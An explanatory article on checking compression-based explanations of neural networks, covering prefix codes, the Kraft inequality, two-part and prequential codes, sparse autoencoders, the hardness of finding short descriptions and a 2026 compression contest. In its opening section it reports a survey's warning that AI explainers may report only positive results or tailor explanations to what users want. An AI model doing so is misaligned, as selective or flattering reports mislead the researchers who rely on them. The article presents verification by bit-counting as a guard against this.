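# Checking compression claims about neural network explanations, and how the score depends on the code

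## What are a code, a decoder and a description length?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a trained neural network by what happens inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. While the network processes an input, such as a text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), it computes further numbers, called activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as a set of techniques for "succinctly explaining" a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: taking the network apart into components,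 forming a hypothesis about what each component does, and testing the hypothesis.

Explanations of neural networks are difficult to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two published accounts of the same model that both looked valid but contradict each other, and other explanations that seemed plausible but corresponded to nothing inside the network. AI systems have also begun to write the explanations themselves. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built agents that search a language model for internal features, propose competing hypotheses about them and refine these by experiment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that language models in this role may report only their positive results or fit an explanation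 to what the user seems to want. They add that a single explaining model can repeat the same error across every feature it analyses.

The obvious ways to check an explanation have weaknesses. In one common test, a second language model reads the explanation and predicts when the feature will be active on new text. The score is the correlation between those predictions and the feature's actual activity, so it is only as reliable as the second model. Comparison with human experts is also imperfect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an automated system that appeared competitive with published expert explanations on six tasks, but such explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and a language model may remember them from its training data.

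Counting bits requires less trust in the explainer, the person or AI system that proposes a description and wants a good score. The explainer hands over a file. The checker, a trusted procedure, runs a known program on the file, compares the output with the target (the activations, weights or outputs that the file is supposed to reproduce), and counts the bits in the file. The explainer's motives and eloquence play no part in this check. A persuasive but false story about a neuron either fails to reproduce the neuron's activations or needs so many corrections that it saves no bits. The meaning of the count depends on the code, which is the rule for what each string of bits stands for.

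### Codes and decoders

A code assigns each possible message a codeword, which is a string of 0s and 1s. The decoder is the program that recovers the message from its codeword. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) define a code by its decoder. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a function D from bit strings to messages, and the description length of a message x is the length of the shortest string that D turns into x.

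L(x) = min { length of y : D(y) = x }

This definition suits a checker because the checker only needs to have D and run it. A message may therefore have many codewords, and the explainer may find one by any method. The only requirement is that no string decodes to two different messages.

The description length L(x) of a target x is the number of bits needed to describe it under a reference code, which is the code and decoder that all competitors in a comparison share. If we have only one explainer's file, its size is an upper bound on L(x), because a shorter string may produce the same output.

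Real files contain many codewords in a row, and the decoder must be able to find where each one ends. Suppose that a has the codeword 0, b has 10 and c has 01. Each letter can be recovered on its own, but the string 010 could mean "ab" or "ca". Changing c's codeword to 11 removes the ambiguity. The result is a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the decoder can read from the left and identify each codeword as soon as it is complete. Commas between codewords would also work, but a comma is a third symbol besides 0 and 1 and would have to be counted in the description length. For every code whose concatenated messages have only one reading, there is a prefix code with exactly the same codeword lengths, as Grünwald notes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, so requiring a prefix code does not make messages longer.

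### The Kraft inequality, and why lengths are probabilities

Short codewords are scarce. There are only two strings of one bit and four of two bits, and in a prefix code each short codeword also rules out every longer string that begins with it. The Kraft inequality states the limit exactly. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then in any prefix code

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all messages that have a codeword.

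To see why, take a code with finitely many codewords, let m be the length of the longest one, and consider all 2^m strings of m bits. A codeword of length L is the beginning of 2^(m−L) of them. No string can begin with two different codewords, since one of the two would then be a prefix of the other. These counts therefore add up to at most 2^m, and dividing by 2^m gives the inequality. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can build a prefix code by assigning strings from shortest to longest and crossing off the continuations of each. The code 0, 10, 11 has the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so no codeword can be added for a fourth letter.

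The terms in the sum behave like probabilities: none is negative and together they come to at most 1. Given a code, one can define P(x) = 2^(−L(x)) and assign anything left over to an outcome that never occurs. In the other direction, take a probability distribution P and set L(x) to −log2 P(x), rounded up to a whole number. Then 2^(−L(x)) is at most P(x), the sum is at most 1, and a prefix code with these lengths exists. Apart from the rounding, which adds less than one bit if the code covers the whole message at once, codes and distributions are interchangeable:

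L(x) = −log2 P(x)

A message with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. If M messages are equally probable, each takes log2 M bits, as in a fixed-length code. Grünwald stresses that someone can use a code without believing that the data really came from the matching distribution. If the data do follow P, the code built from P has a shorter average length than a code built from any other distribution.

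The same budget is why no code can compress every string. Any code can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the strings of a given length by more than k bits. Grünwald calculates that a code fixed before 10,000 tosses of a fair coin has less than a one in a million chance of saving more than 20 bits on the result. A code designed for an expected target can do much better on that target. Might's *Impossibly good compression* gives the example of a compressor that will only ever receive the files 000 and 101, and so writes them as 0 and 1. In a prefix code, these two codewords use up the budget, so the other six three-bit files cannot have codewords.

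### Two-part codes and the shortest description

An explanation usually leaves something unexplained, and an honest count has to include it. A two-part code does this by stating a model H first and then the data D with the model's help. The total is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(D|H) is the number of bits for the data once the decoder has the model. When H is a probability distribution, L(D|H) is −log2 P(D|H).

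A sequence of 10,000 bits takes 10,000 bits to write out in full. If exactly one bit in five is a 1, in no visible pattern, a two-part description is shorter. The first part states how many 1s there are, a number between 0 and 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The second part encodes the sequence using the fact that one fifth of the bits are 1s. Each 1 then takes log2 5, or about 2.32 bits, and each 0 takes about 0.32 bits, for a total of about 7,220 bits. The two parts together take about 7,234 bits, a saving of more than a quarter, which comes entirely from 1s being rarer than 0s. A richer model might also include, for instance, a tendency for 1s to follow 1s. It takes more bits to state, so it shortens the whole description only if it shortens the second part by more than that.

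The minimum description length (MDL) principle turns this sum into a rule of inference. Broadly, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. The statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), that paper also introduced and analysed the two-part code for models with adjustable parameters. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method in 1968.

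Grünwald argues that the only reasonable choice for L(D|H) is minus the logarithm of the probability that H assigns to D. No such argument picks out a code for H, so L(H) can be large or small depending on the code chosen. Grünwald concedes that the simple two-part procedure is therefore "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Later versions of MDL reduce this danger for many statistical models by encoding the data with a family of models at once. An explanation of a neural network, which may mix prose, program code and tables of numbers, does not obviously belong to any such family.

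One response is to let the description be any computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed general-purpose programming language or machine. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A sequence of 2,500 repetitions of 0001 has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it, and so do the first million digits of π. A typical record of coin tosses has a complexity close to its own length. The definition still mentions U, and a change of language can shift K(x), though by no more than a constant that does not depend on x, a result that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves as the invariance theorem. The greater obstacle in practice is that no program can compute K(x)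 for every x. Scores in actual use therefore rest on narrower codes, for which one can at least count the bits of any given description.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish several measures of how simple an explanation is, including the number of things it posits, its length in bits and its Kolmogorov complexity. They note that different measures may rank the same explanations differently. Their symbol for the length in bits has a subscript for the background theory, which is what the reader already knows.

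### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the work on description length in interpretability concerns one kind of explanation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. At a chosen place in the large network, each token produces a list of d numbers, h. Single entries of h are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE maps h to a much longer list z, often many times d in length, in which almost every entry is zero. It then approximates h by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry of z, scaled by that entry's value. The entries of z are the features, and the collection of directions is the dictionary. In the standard form described by Barez and colleagues, training minimises the squared error between h and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in z, which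 pushes most of them to zero. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. One such name might be "Python code that opens files".

An SAE fits the two-part scheme closely. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending the activations to a friend: the sender transmits the feature values z for every token, and also the dictionary with which the friend turns them back into activations. The description length is the sum of the two. The cost of the dictionary arises once, while the cost of the feature values grows with the number of tokens and dominates in a large dataset. The reconstruction is only approximate, so Ayonrinde and colleagues look for the shortest description whose error stays below a set tolerance. (SAE researchers call the dictionary the "decoder". It is only part of what a checker's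 decoder needs, which also includes the rules for reading the numbers in the file.)

Such a score would be useful because two SAEs can produce different features for the same activations. Hu and colleagues point out that an SAE's features are not the only possible decomposition of a network's activity. A count of bits could rank the two sets of features, but only after someone decides how many bits a feature value takes.

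### Sixteen tokens out of 1,024

An invented example shows how much the description length depends on the code. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, numbered from 0 to 1,023, and one of its neurons fires on exactly 16 of them. The target is the set of these 16 tokens. Here are five codes for it.

| Code | Content of the message | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | one bit for every token in the vocabulary | 1,024 |
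| List | 16 token numbers of 10 bits each | 160 |
| Fixed rate | yes or no for every token, at a firing probability of 1/64 | about 119 |
| Catalogue | the number of this set in a catalogue of all 16-element sets | about 116 |
| Run | the first token and the number of tokens, 10 bits each | 20 |

The list wastes bits by recording an order that the set doesn't have. Sixteen tokens can be arranged in about 2^44 orders, and all of these lists decode to the same set. The catalogue includes each set only once, which saves about 44 bits. There are about 6 × 10^34 sets of 16 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 115.6. The catalogue treats all these sets as equally likely. The fixed-rate code treats each token as an independent draw and uses only about three bits more than the catalogue.

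The list and the catalogue work only if the decoder already has the number of tokens on which the neuron fires, which is 16. Otherwise, the message must include that number. Grünwald describes a simple prefix code for whole numbers that uses 2 log2 k + 1 bits for the number k, so 16 takes 9 bits. Including it lengthens the list to 169 bits and the catalogue to 125.

The run code gives a far shorter message, but it works only if the 16 tokens are consecutive in the vocabulary. For tokens 512 to 527, the message is "a run of 16 starting at token 512". Only 1,009 of the 6 × 10^34 sets of 16 tokens have this form, and the run code has no codeword for the others. To cover every case, a checker can combine two codes with a leading bit, where 0 means a run follows and 1 means a count and a catalogue number follow. This neuron then takes 21 bits, and a neuron with 16 scattered tokens takes 126.

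If the order of the vocabulary was fixed before anyone looked at the neuron, whatever determined that order very probably has something to do with what the neuron responds to, because the chance that 16 tokens picked at random form a run is below one in 10^31. If the explainer chose the order after seeing which tokens make the neuron fire, the 21 bits are not evidence of any such connection. The new order has to single out those 16 tokens among all the sets of 16 to place them at positions 512 to 527, and that takes the same 116 bits as before. Those bits are now in the decoder instead of the message, and the 21-bit count does not include the decoder.

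In the extreme case, a code needs no vocabulary. Grünwald remarks that once the data are known, one can always design a code that assigns the codeword "1" to exactly these data and no codeword to anything else. Under that code, the neuron's description length is one bit.

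## How is a claimed length checked, and why is a short description hard to find?

The checker settles the target and the decoder before accepting any descriptions, to rule out codes made to fit the data. The rest of the check is mechanical and usually quick.

### The check step by step

1. The checker fixes the target and the decoder. The target should be a stored file, because "the activations of this network on this text" can come out slightly differently on another machine.
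2. The checker runs the decoder on the description alone, with no internet connection and no other files within reach, and stops it if it exceeds a set time or amount of memory. Some limit is unavoidable, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever halt.
3. The checker compares the output with the target. In a lossless code every bit has to agree. A code that tolerates errors needs a rule for them, and that rule also has to be in place before the description arrives.
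4. The checker counts every bit that the explainer supplied. This includes settings typed on the command line, auxiliary files and any program code that is not part of the reference decoder.

If the decoder relies on the operating system to find the end of a file, counting the file's bits misses the information carried by its length, which is up to about 20 bits for a file of a million bits. A prefix code avoids this because the decoder can find the end from the code itself.

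*The Million Random Digit Challenge* (Nelson, 2009) describes an open contest to compress a file of a million random decimal digits prepared at RAND, an American research institute. The file is about 415,000 bytes. A contestant must supply a program that recreates it, and the program and its data together must be smaller than the file. Nobody had succeeded between 2002 and the time of Nelson's post.

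### Why a pass is evidence

Suppose someone proposes a probability distribution P for the target, for instance that its bits are fair coin tosses. The code that matches P takes −log2 P(x) bits for a target x. An explainer submits a description that is k bits shorter, using a reference code fixed beforehand. If the target came from P, the probability of such a saving is at most 2^(−k).

The proof takes three lines. Let A be the set of all targets that the reference code compresses this well, so that L(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) − k for every x in A. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−k) · 2^(−L(x)). Adding this up over A gives

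P(A) ≤ 2^(−k) · Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 2^(−k),

where the last step is the Kraft inequality.

The proof puts no limit on the explainer's effort. L(x) is already the length of the shortest codeword for x, so an explainer who tries a trillion descriptions and submits the best one gains nothing that the bound has not allowed for. (Choosing among several codes is another matter, and the bound then needs a correction.)

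The combined code describes the neuron that fires on tokens 512 to 527 in 21 bits. If its 16 tokens were picked at random from the vocabulary, the matching code would need 115.6 bits, which is 94.6 bits more. By the bound, the probability of saving that much by chance is at most about 3 in 10^29.

How much a pass proves depends on P. The 10,000-bit sequence in which one bit in five is a 1 has a two-part description of 7,234 bits. This is 2,766 bits shorter than the fair-coin code, which rules out the fair coin. The same description saves nothing against a coin that gives a 1 with probability one fifth, because the matching code takes about 7,219 bits. The activations of a trained network never resemble fair coin tosses, so a description that is only shorter than the raw file rules out a hypothesis nobody held. A better comparison is with the shortest available code that doesn't use the explanation.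 Like every code, it has a matching distribution, so the bound applies directly to the difference between the two lengths.

### Shorter descriptions may exist

Passing the check establishes an upper bound on the description length. Describing the neuron with 16 scattered tokens takes 126 bits under the combined code, but if the decoder accepts arbitrary programs, a rule nobody has thought of may produce the same 16 tokens in 40 bits.

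It would also be useful to certify that no description shorter than N bits exists, but Chaitin proved that every procedure for doing so fails beyond a certain N. Suppose a procedure accepts only correct proofs of statements of the form "no program shorter than N bits prints x". We can then write a program that generates all possible proofs one after another, applies the procedure to each, stops at the first accepted proof with N equal to one million, and prints the x from that proof. This program contains the procedure, a loop and the number N. If the procedure and the loop take 100,000 bits and the number takes about 40, the program has about 100,040 bits. If the search succeeded, this program would print a string proven to have no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The search therefore never succeeds, and the procedure can't certify a million-bit minimum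 for any string.

The same argument shows why Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, since a program that computed K(x) could serve as the certifying procedure. Few strings can be shortened by much, so a string of two million coin tosses almost certainly needs more than a million bits, but the checker cannot certify this for any particular string. A contest score therefore ranks the descriptions that people have found so far.

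### When checking stops being cheap

A very short description may take very long to decode. Nelson discusses storing the million random digits as an offset into the digits of π, where they presumably appear. The program would be tiny, but a particular string of a million digits should be expected only after about 10^1,000,000 places, so the offset would also have about a million digits and nothing would be saved. Even if the offset happened to have a compact form, no computer could finish running the decoder.

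Complexity theorists have two standard ways to take time into account. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of this field, define both. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity fixes a limit of t steps in advance:

K^t(x) = min { length of p : U(p) prints x within t steps }.

Leonid Levin's measure, written Kt, has no fixed limit and adds a charge for time:

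Kt(x) = min { length of p + log2 t : U(p) prints x within t steps }.

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit. The running time enters as a logarithm because a search through all programs in a sensible order finds one of length ℓ and running time t after roughly 2^ℓ · t steps, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log2 t. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) proposes reversing K^t by requiring the description to be close to the shortest possible and then finding the least time needed to decode it.

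A practical check needs a hard limit on running time as well as Levin's penalty, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a billion steps a second, a decoder that runs for 2^40 steps finishes in about 18 minutes, and its penalty is 40 bits. A decoder that runs for 2^60 steps takes 36 years, but its penalty is only 60 bits.

Small differences in arithmetic can also make a check fail. Many strong compressors use arithmetic coding, which turns the whole message into a single number. Each symbol narrows the interval containing that number in proportion to the probability a model gave the symbol, and the total length comes within a few bits of −log2 P(x). The decoder must compute the same probabilities to undo each step. If one probability differs in its last digit, the decoder may pick a wrong symbol and then base all its later predictions on the wrong history.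 This can happen with ordinary floating-point numbers because their sums can depend on the order of addition. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of products in an order that can vary with the hardware and the software version. The checker can avoid the problem by requiring whole-number arithmetic or by naming the exact machine and software version on which the result counts.

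### Codes whose decoder has to learn

Both difficulties arise in prequential codes, which encode data one piece at a time and use everything sent so far to predict the next piece. In the 10,000-bit sequence, after n bits, of which a were 1s, sender and receiver both set the probability that the next bit is a 1 to (a + 1)/(n + 2). Neither needs to know in advance that one bit in five is a 1. This code takes about 7,226 bits in total, slightly less than the 7,234 of the two-part code. With the best fixed probability chosen in hindsight, the data would take about 7,219 bits. The difference of about 7 bits, called the regret, arises because sender and receiver have to learn the frequency along the way.

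In the version for neural networks that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe, a training run takes the place of the counter. The sender wants to transmit the labels y of a set of images x that the receiver already has. The two also share the network's architecture, its initial weights, and the training procedure with all its settings. They divide the data into K blocks. The sender encodes each block with a network trained on all the earlier blocks, so the length is

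L = Σ −log2 Q_t(y_i | x_i),

where Q_t is the prediction of the network trained on the first t blocks and i runs over the items in block t + 1. The receiver decodes a block, trains on it, and is then ready for the next. No weights ever pass between them, yet the receiver ends up with the trained network.

This avoids having to choose a code for millions of weights. Yang and colleagues also prove that, when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights under the distribution that the training procedure induces. In their experiments on two standard collections of small images, the correlation between the regret and the gap between training and test performance was 0.9 or more.

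Checking a prequential length by decoding takes more computation than training once on the full data. With ten equal blocks and training from scratch each time, it takes about four and a half times as much. With one label per block, 50,000 images would require 49,999 training runs. Every run also has to reproduce the sender's network exactly, including rounding errors. Anyone can compute the same length without decoding, by adding up the losses on each new block from a training log, so a reported prequential length may be one that no one has confirmed by decoding.

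### Why the search is hard

A time limit makes the shortest description computable in principle, by running every program of up to s bits for t steps and checking which ones print x. For s = 100, at a billion programs a second, this takes about 4 × 10^13 years.

Whether a much faster method exists is a form of the P versus NP question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can verify a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. MINKT is the problem of deciding, for a string x and numbers s and t, whether K^t(x) ≤ s. It is in NP (with t polynomial in the length of x) because the evidence for a "yes" is the short program, which the checker verifies by running it and comparing its output with x.

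If P equalled NP, short descriptions would be easy to find. *The program is still there* (2026) describes a method that first finds the smallest length for which a fast program exists, then determines the program one bit at a time, starting by asking whether a fast program of that length begins with 0. Each of these questions is in NP, so each would have a quick answer.

Most researchers expect the opposite, and modern cryptography depends on it. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, even on typical inputs. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm solves MINKT. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved a tighter connection in 2020, which *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states in full. For any polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n steps, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly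 hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm errs with probability at least 1/p(n) on uniformly random n-bit strings, for all large n. According to *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam later extended the equivalence from uniformly random strings to any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

The theorem is about exact values, but a good approximation would be enough for an explainer. Most random strings are incompressible, so for a random string of n bits the answer "about n" is nearly always close. For structured targets, *The program is still there* uses a standard argument to show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can reliably find even a poor approximation. One-way functions can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long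 string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If the seed is 1,000 bits and the output is a million, every output has a description of little more than 1,000 bits. An efficient algorithm that could find even a 500,000-bit description of such outputs could tell them from real coin tosses, which almost never have a description that short. So for large enough seeds, no efficient algorithm finds such a description with more than negligible probability.

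Trained networks contain strings whose short descriptions are hard to find. Training usually starts from weights that a pseudorandom generator produced, and an explainer who is not told the seed will have trouble finding it from those weights.

### Small circuits

A related problem for explanations in the form of logic circuits is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP). The task is to decide, given the complete table of a function's yes-or-no outputs, whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the function. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a small circuit is a compressed form of the table with a convenient decoder, which can return any single entry.

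The neuron with 1,024 possible tokens fits this definition because each token number has ten bits. Tokens 512 to 527 are those whose first bit is 1 and whose next five bits are 0. If negation is free, five two-input AND gates can identify them. No smaller circuit can, because the answer depends on six bits, and combining six inputs into one output takes at least five two-input gates. So in a narrow language, the checker can sometimes prove that a description is the shortest. For a neuron with 16 scattered tokens, nobody knows a general method that is much better than search.

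MCSP is in NP. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for it would solve them all. Whether MCSP is NP-complete has been an open question since Levin's work in the 1970s, and *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) still listed it among the field's major unsolved problems in March 2026. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) gives strong evidence that it is NP-complete by proving hardness in a setting where every program can consult the same random function. Complexity theorists have also proved NP-hardness for a version in which the table has gaps, which is the version an explainer faces after observing a neuron on only some of its inputs.

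### Where the theory stands in late 2026

AI systems settled several famous questions in this field in the autumn of 2026, but the main questions about short descriptions are still open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model produced by early October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. None of the titles concerns MCSP or MINKT. The survey by Goldberg and colleagues, dated a week later, still lists as open the question of whether a fast algorithm for MINKT would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Nobody has even proved that Kt cannot be computed in polynomial time, although the corresponding decision problem lies in a class known to be larger than P.

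One result of that autumn did weaken the evidence for hardness. The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain type of logical formula, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. In October OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Several theorems about minimum descriptions had assumed ETH, for example in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which had appeared only in July. Such theorems no longer show that their problems are hard, though the problems may still be hard. Fortnow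 notes that the algorithm brings no general speed-up for NP.

Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) proved under different assumptions that several problems of this family are NP-hard. They assumed that a strong form of program obfuscation is possible and that no proof system for propositional logic is close to optimal. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether problems could be hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs, which matters to an explainer who never meets the worst case. They proved that ruling out this possibility for the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that includes NP, is equivalent to showing that if there is a fast method for estimating time-bounded complexity with a generous allowance for running time, there is also one with a tight allowance.

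P versus NP was still open at the beginning of December. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no proof will come within his lifetime "by man or machine", since a proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible efficient algorithm. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, so their existence is also unproved, and the hardness results that depend on it are conditional.

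A search that is hard in this sense can still often succeed in practice. Finding a formal proof is another search whose result is easy to check. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that people used to joke that a proof of P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes, because an algorithm could then find the other proofs. He observes that AI models now find important proofs without such an algorithm. AI explainers may likewise find short descriptions of many networks even if no method works for all targets.

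In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that once a formal verifier for explanations exists, finding them is a search with an easily computed objective. If explanations were always smaller than the networks they explain, one could search for the explanation alongside the network without more computation than finding the network takes. ARC gives a counterexample to that premise. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, fit into perhaps 200 bits, but some regularity in its behaviour may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC instead conjectures, without proof, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the network. Pseudorandom strings are a reason for caution, since they take little computation to produce but, if one-way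 functions exist, are infeasible to explain from the output alone. The conjecture is more plausible for an explainer who can follow the training from the start than for one who receives only the finished weights.

### The 2026 compression challenge

*The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that put the check into practice, with organisers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. Contestants submitted a compressor and a decompressor. The 16 target files included protein sequences, program code, Wikipedia text, measurements from a particle physics experiment, raw astronomical images and pseudorandom data. Eight files were public during the contest. The other eight, different examples of broadly the same kinds of data, stayed hidden until the final evaluation.

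The programs could use at most 8 GB of memory, and the decompressor could be no larger than 1 MB. For each file, a script compressed the original, decompressed the result and compared the SHA-256 values of the original and decompressed files. SHA-256 is a function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same value. A single failed file made a compressor's total invalid. The script ran everything three times on an ordinary laptop and kept the median timings. The submissions included 117 valid compressors, many of them successive versions from the same group.

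The table shows some of the entries together with existing compressors (paq8px-1, gzip and zstd-1), over all 16 files.

| Compressor | Bits per original byte | Compression (seconds) | Decompression (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xEnc3 | 4.430 | 453 | 457 |
| paq8px-1 | 4.463 | 7,637 | 7,643 |
| G7-V10 | 4.557 | 12 | 2.5 |
| G9-V1 | 4.823 | 118 | 119 |
| gzip | 5.326 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| zstd-1 | 5.331 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

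For paq8px-1, xEnc3 and G9-V1, decompression took as long as compression. In compressors such as G9-V1 and paq8px-1, a model predicts every bit from the bits before it, and the decoder has to repeat all those predictions. Checking a claimed length therefore takes much less work than inventing a good compressor, but not always less than running one. When the organisers tested selected programs on four further files of 250 million symbols each, they left out paq8px-1 because it would have taken too long. G9-V1 produced the smallest total on those files, 4.565 bits per byte compared with 4.616 for the established compressor lzma-9, but it took 2,204 seconds to decompress them, while lzma-9 took 18. G9-V1 contains a small neural network that learns as it goes, and its designers used fixed-point arithmetic throughout so that the encoder and decoder would always compute the same predictions.

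The ranking counted the size of the compressed files but not that of the decompressor, which only had to stay within its size cap. A contestant could in principle have stored up to 1 MB of data about the public files in the decompressor. xEnc3 beat paq8px-1 by 158,931 bytes, less than a sixth of that amount. There is no sign that stored data decided the result, and it would not have helped on the hidden files.

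One entry, G7-V10, did exploit a public file, by legitimate means. File D was a pseudorandom sequence, which ordinary compressors store at essentially its full size. G7-V10 first tests whether its input looks random. If it does, the program assumes that the input came from rand(), a widely used generator in C, and tries every seed from 0 to 65,535. One seed reproduced all of file D, so G7-V10 stored only 14 bytes, which identify the generator, the seed and the original length. This helped it place fourth by compressed size.

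The 14-byte description of file D is beyond doubt, because if the file were truly random, the chance that any of 65,536 seeds would reproduce it would be negligible. But the same program, G7-V10, failed to compress the hidden file L, a pseudorandom sequence made with a different seed. The organisers therefore treat the success on D as a specialised reconstruction and rate G7-V10's general compression as more modest. Its search covers every seed up to 65,535, so the seed of L presumably lies outside that range. In that case L has a description about as short as D's, and G7-V10 missed it because the search ended too early. Searching all 32-bit seeds would take 65,536 times as many attempts, which is feasible. If the file came from a cryptographic generator with a 1,000-bit seed, an exhaustive search would not be feasible, and the table would list the file at its full size.

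## How much can the choice of description language change the length?

Contestants in the 2026 challenge wrote their own decompressors, so each entry had its own description language. File D took 14 bytes in G7-V10's language but about its full size in gzip's. The invariance theorem, from the 1960s, limits how much description lengths can differ between general-purpose languages, but the limit is too loose to help much with explanations of tens or hundreds of bits.

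### The invariance theorem

A machine U is universal if it can imitate any other machine V after reading a suitable string. From then on, U treats the rest of its input exactly as V would. Such a string is a translator, like an interpreter for one programming language written in another. If c(U,V) is the length of the shortest translator, then for every target x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(U,V).

To prove this, let p be a shortest program that prints x on V. If we put the shortest translator in front of p and run the result on U, U simulates V and prints x. The combined program has K_V(x) + c(U,V) bits, so the shortest program for x on U is no longer than that. If V is also universal, the same argument with U and V swapped gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c(V,U). Müller proves this form of the theorem in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*.

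Neither constant depends on x, so the same limit applies whether the target is a hundred bits long or a billion. Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his conclusion that the complexity of *War and Peace* is practically unique. The novel takes millions of bits even after compression, so a difference of a few hundred hardly matters.

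The constants added by the choice of description language matter a great deal for short targets. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that the possible constants vary so widely that they greatly affect any estimate of K(x).

John Tromp's binary lambda calculus shows how small the constants can get. Lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, and Tromp gave it a compact binary encoding. An interpreter for it, written in the language itself, takes about 210 bits. A universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose published takes 5,495 bits in its own encoding. Tromp also worked out translators between lambda calculus and combinatory logic, a closely related language without variables. A 130-bit translator is enough to simulate combinatory logic in lambda calculus, and 617 bits are enough for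 the other direction.

Even these constants are large next to many explanations. Describing the neuron that fires on 16 scattered tokens takes 126 bits under the combined code, less than the shorter of the two translators. On Tromp's machine, the routine that reads a string and detects where it ends takes 413 bits alone.

*Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several other small machines besides Tromp's. They are designed so that theorems can contain specific numbers instead of unnamed constants, and one of them is another binary encoding of lambda calculus. Preferring simple languages therefore narrows the choice but still leaves more than one option.

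### A machine with a favourite target

Müller gives an example of how large the constant can be. It starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on that machine. A second machine prints s when its input is 0. If the input begins with a 1, it drops that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would.

The description length of s falls from about a million bits to one, and every other description gets one bit longer. The new machine is universal, and its codewords satisfy the Kraft inequality because the codeword 0 uses half of the allowed total and the entire old code fits into the other half.

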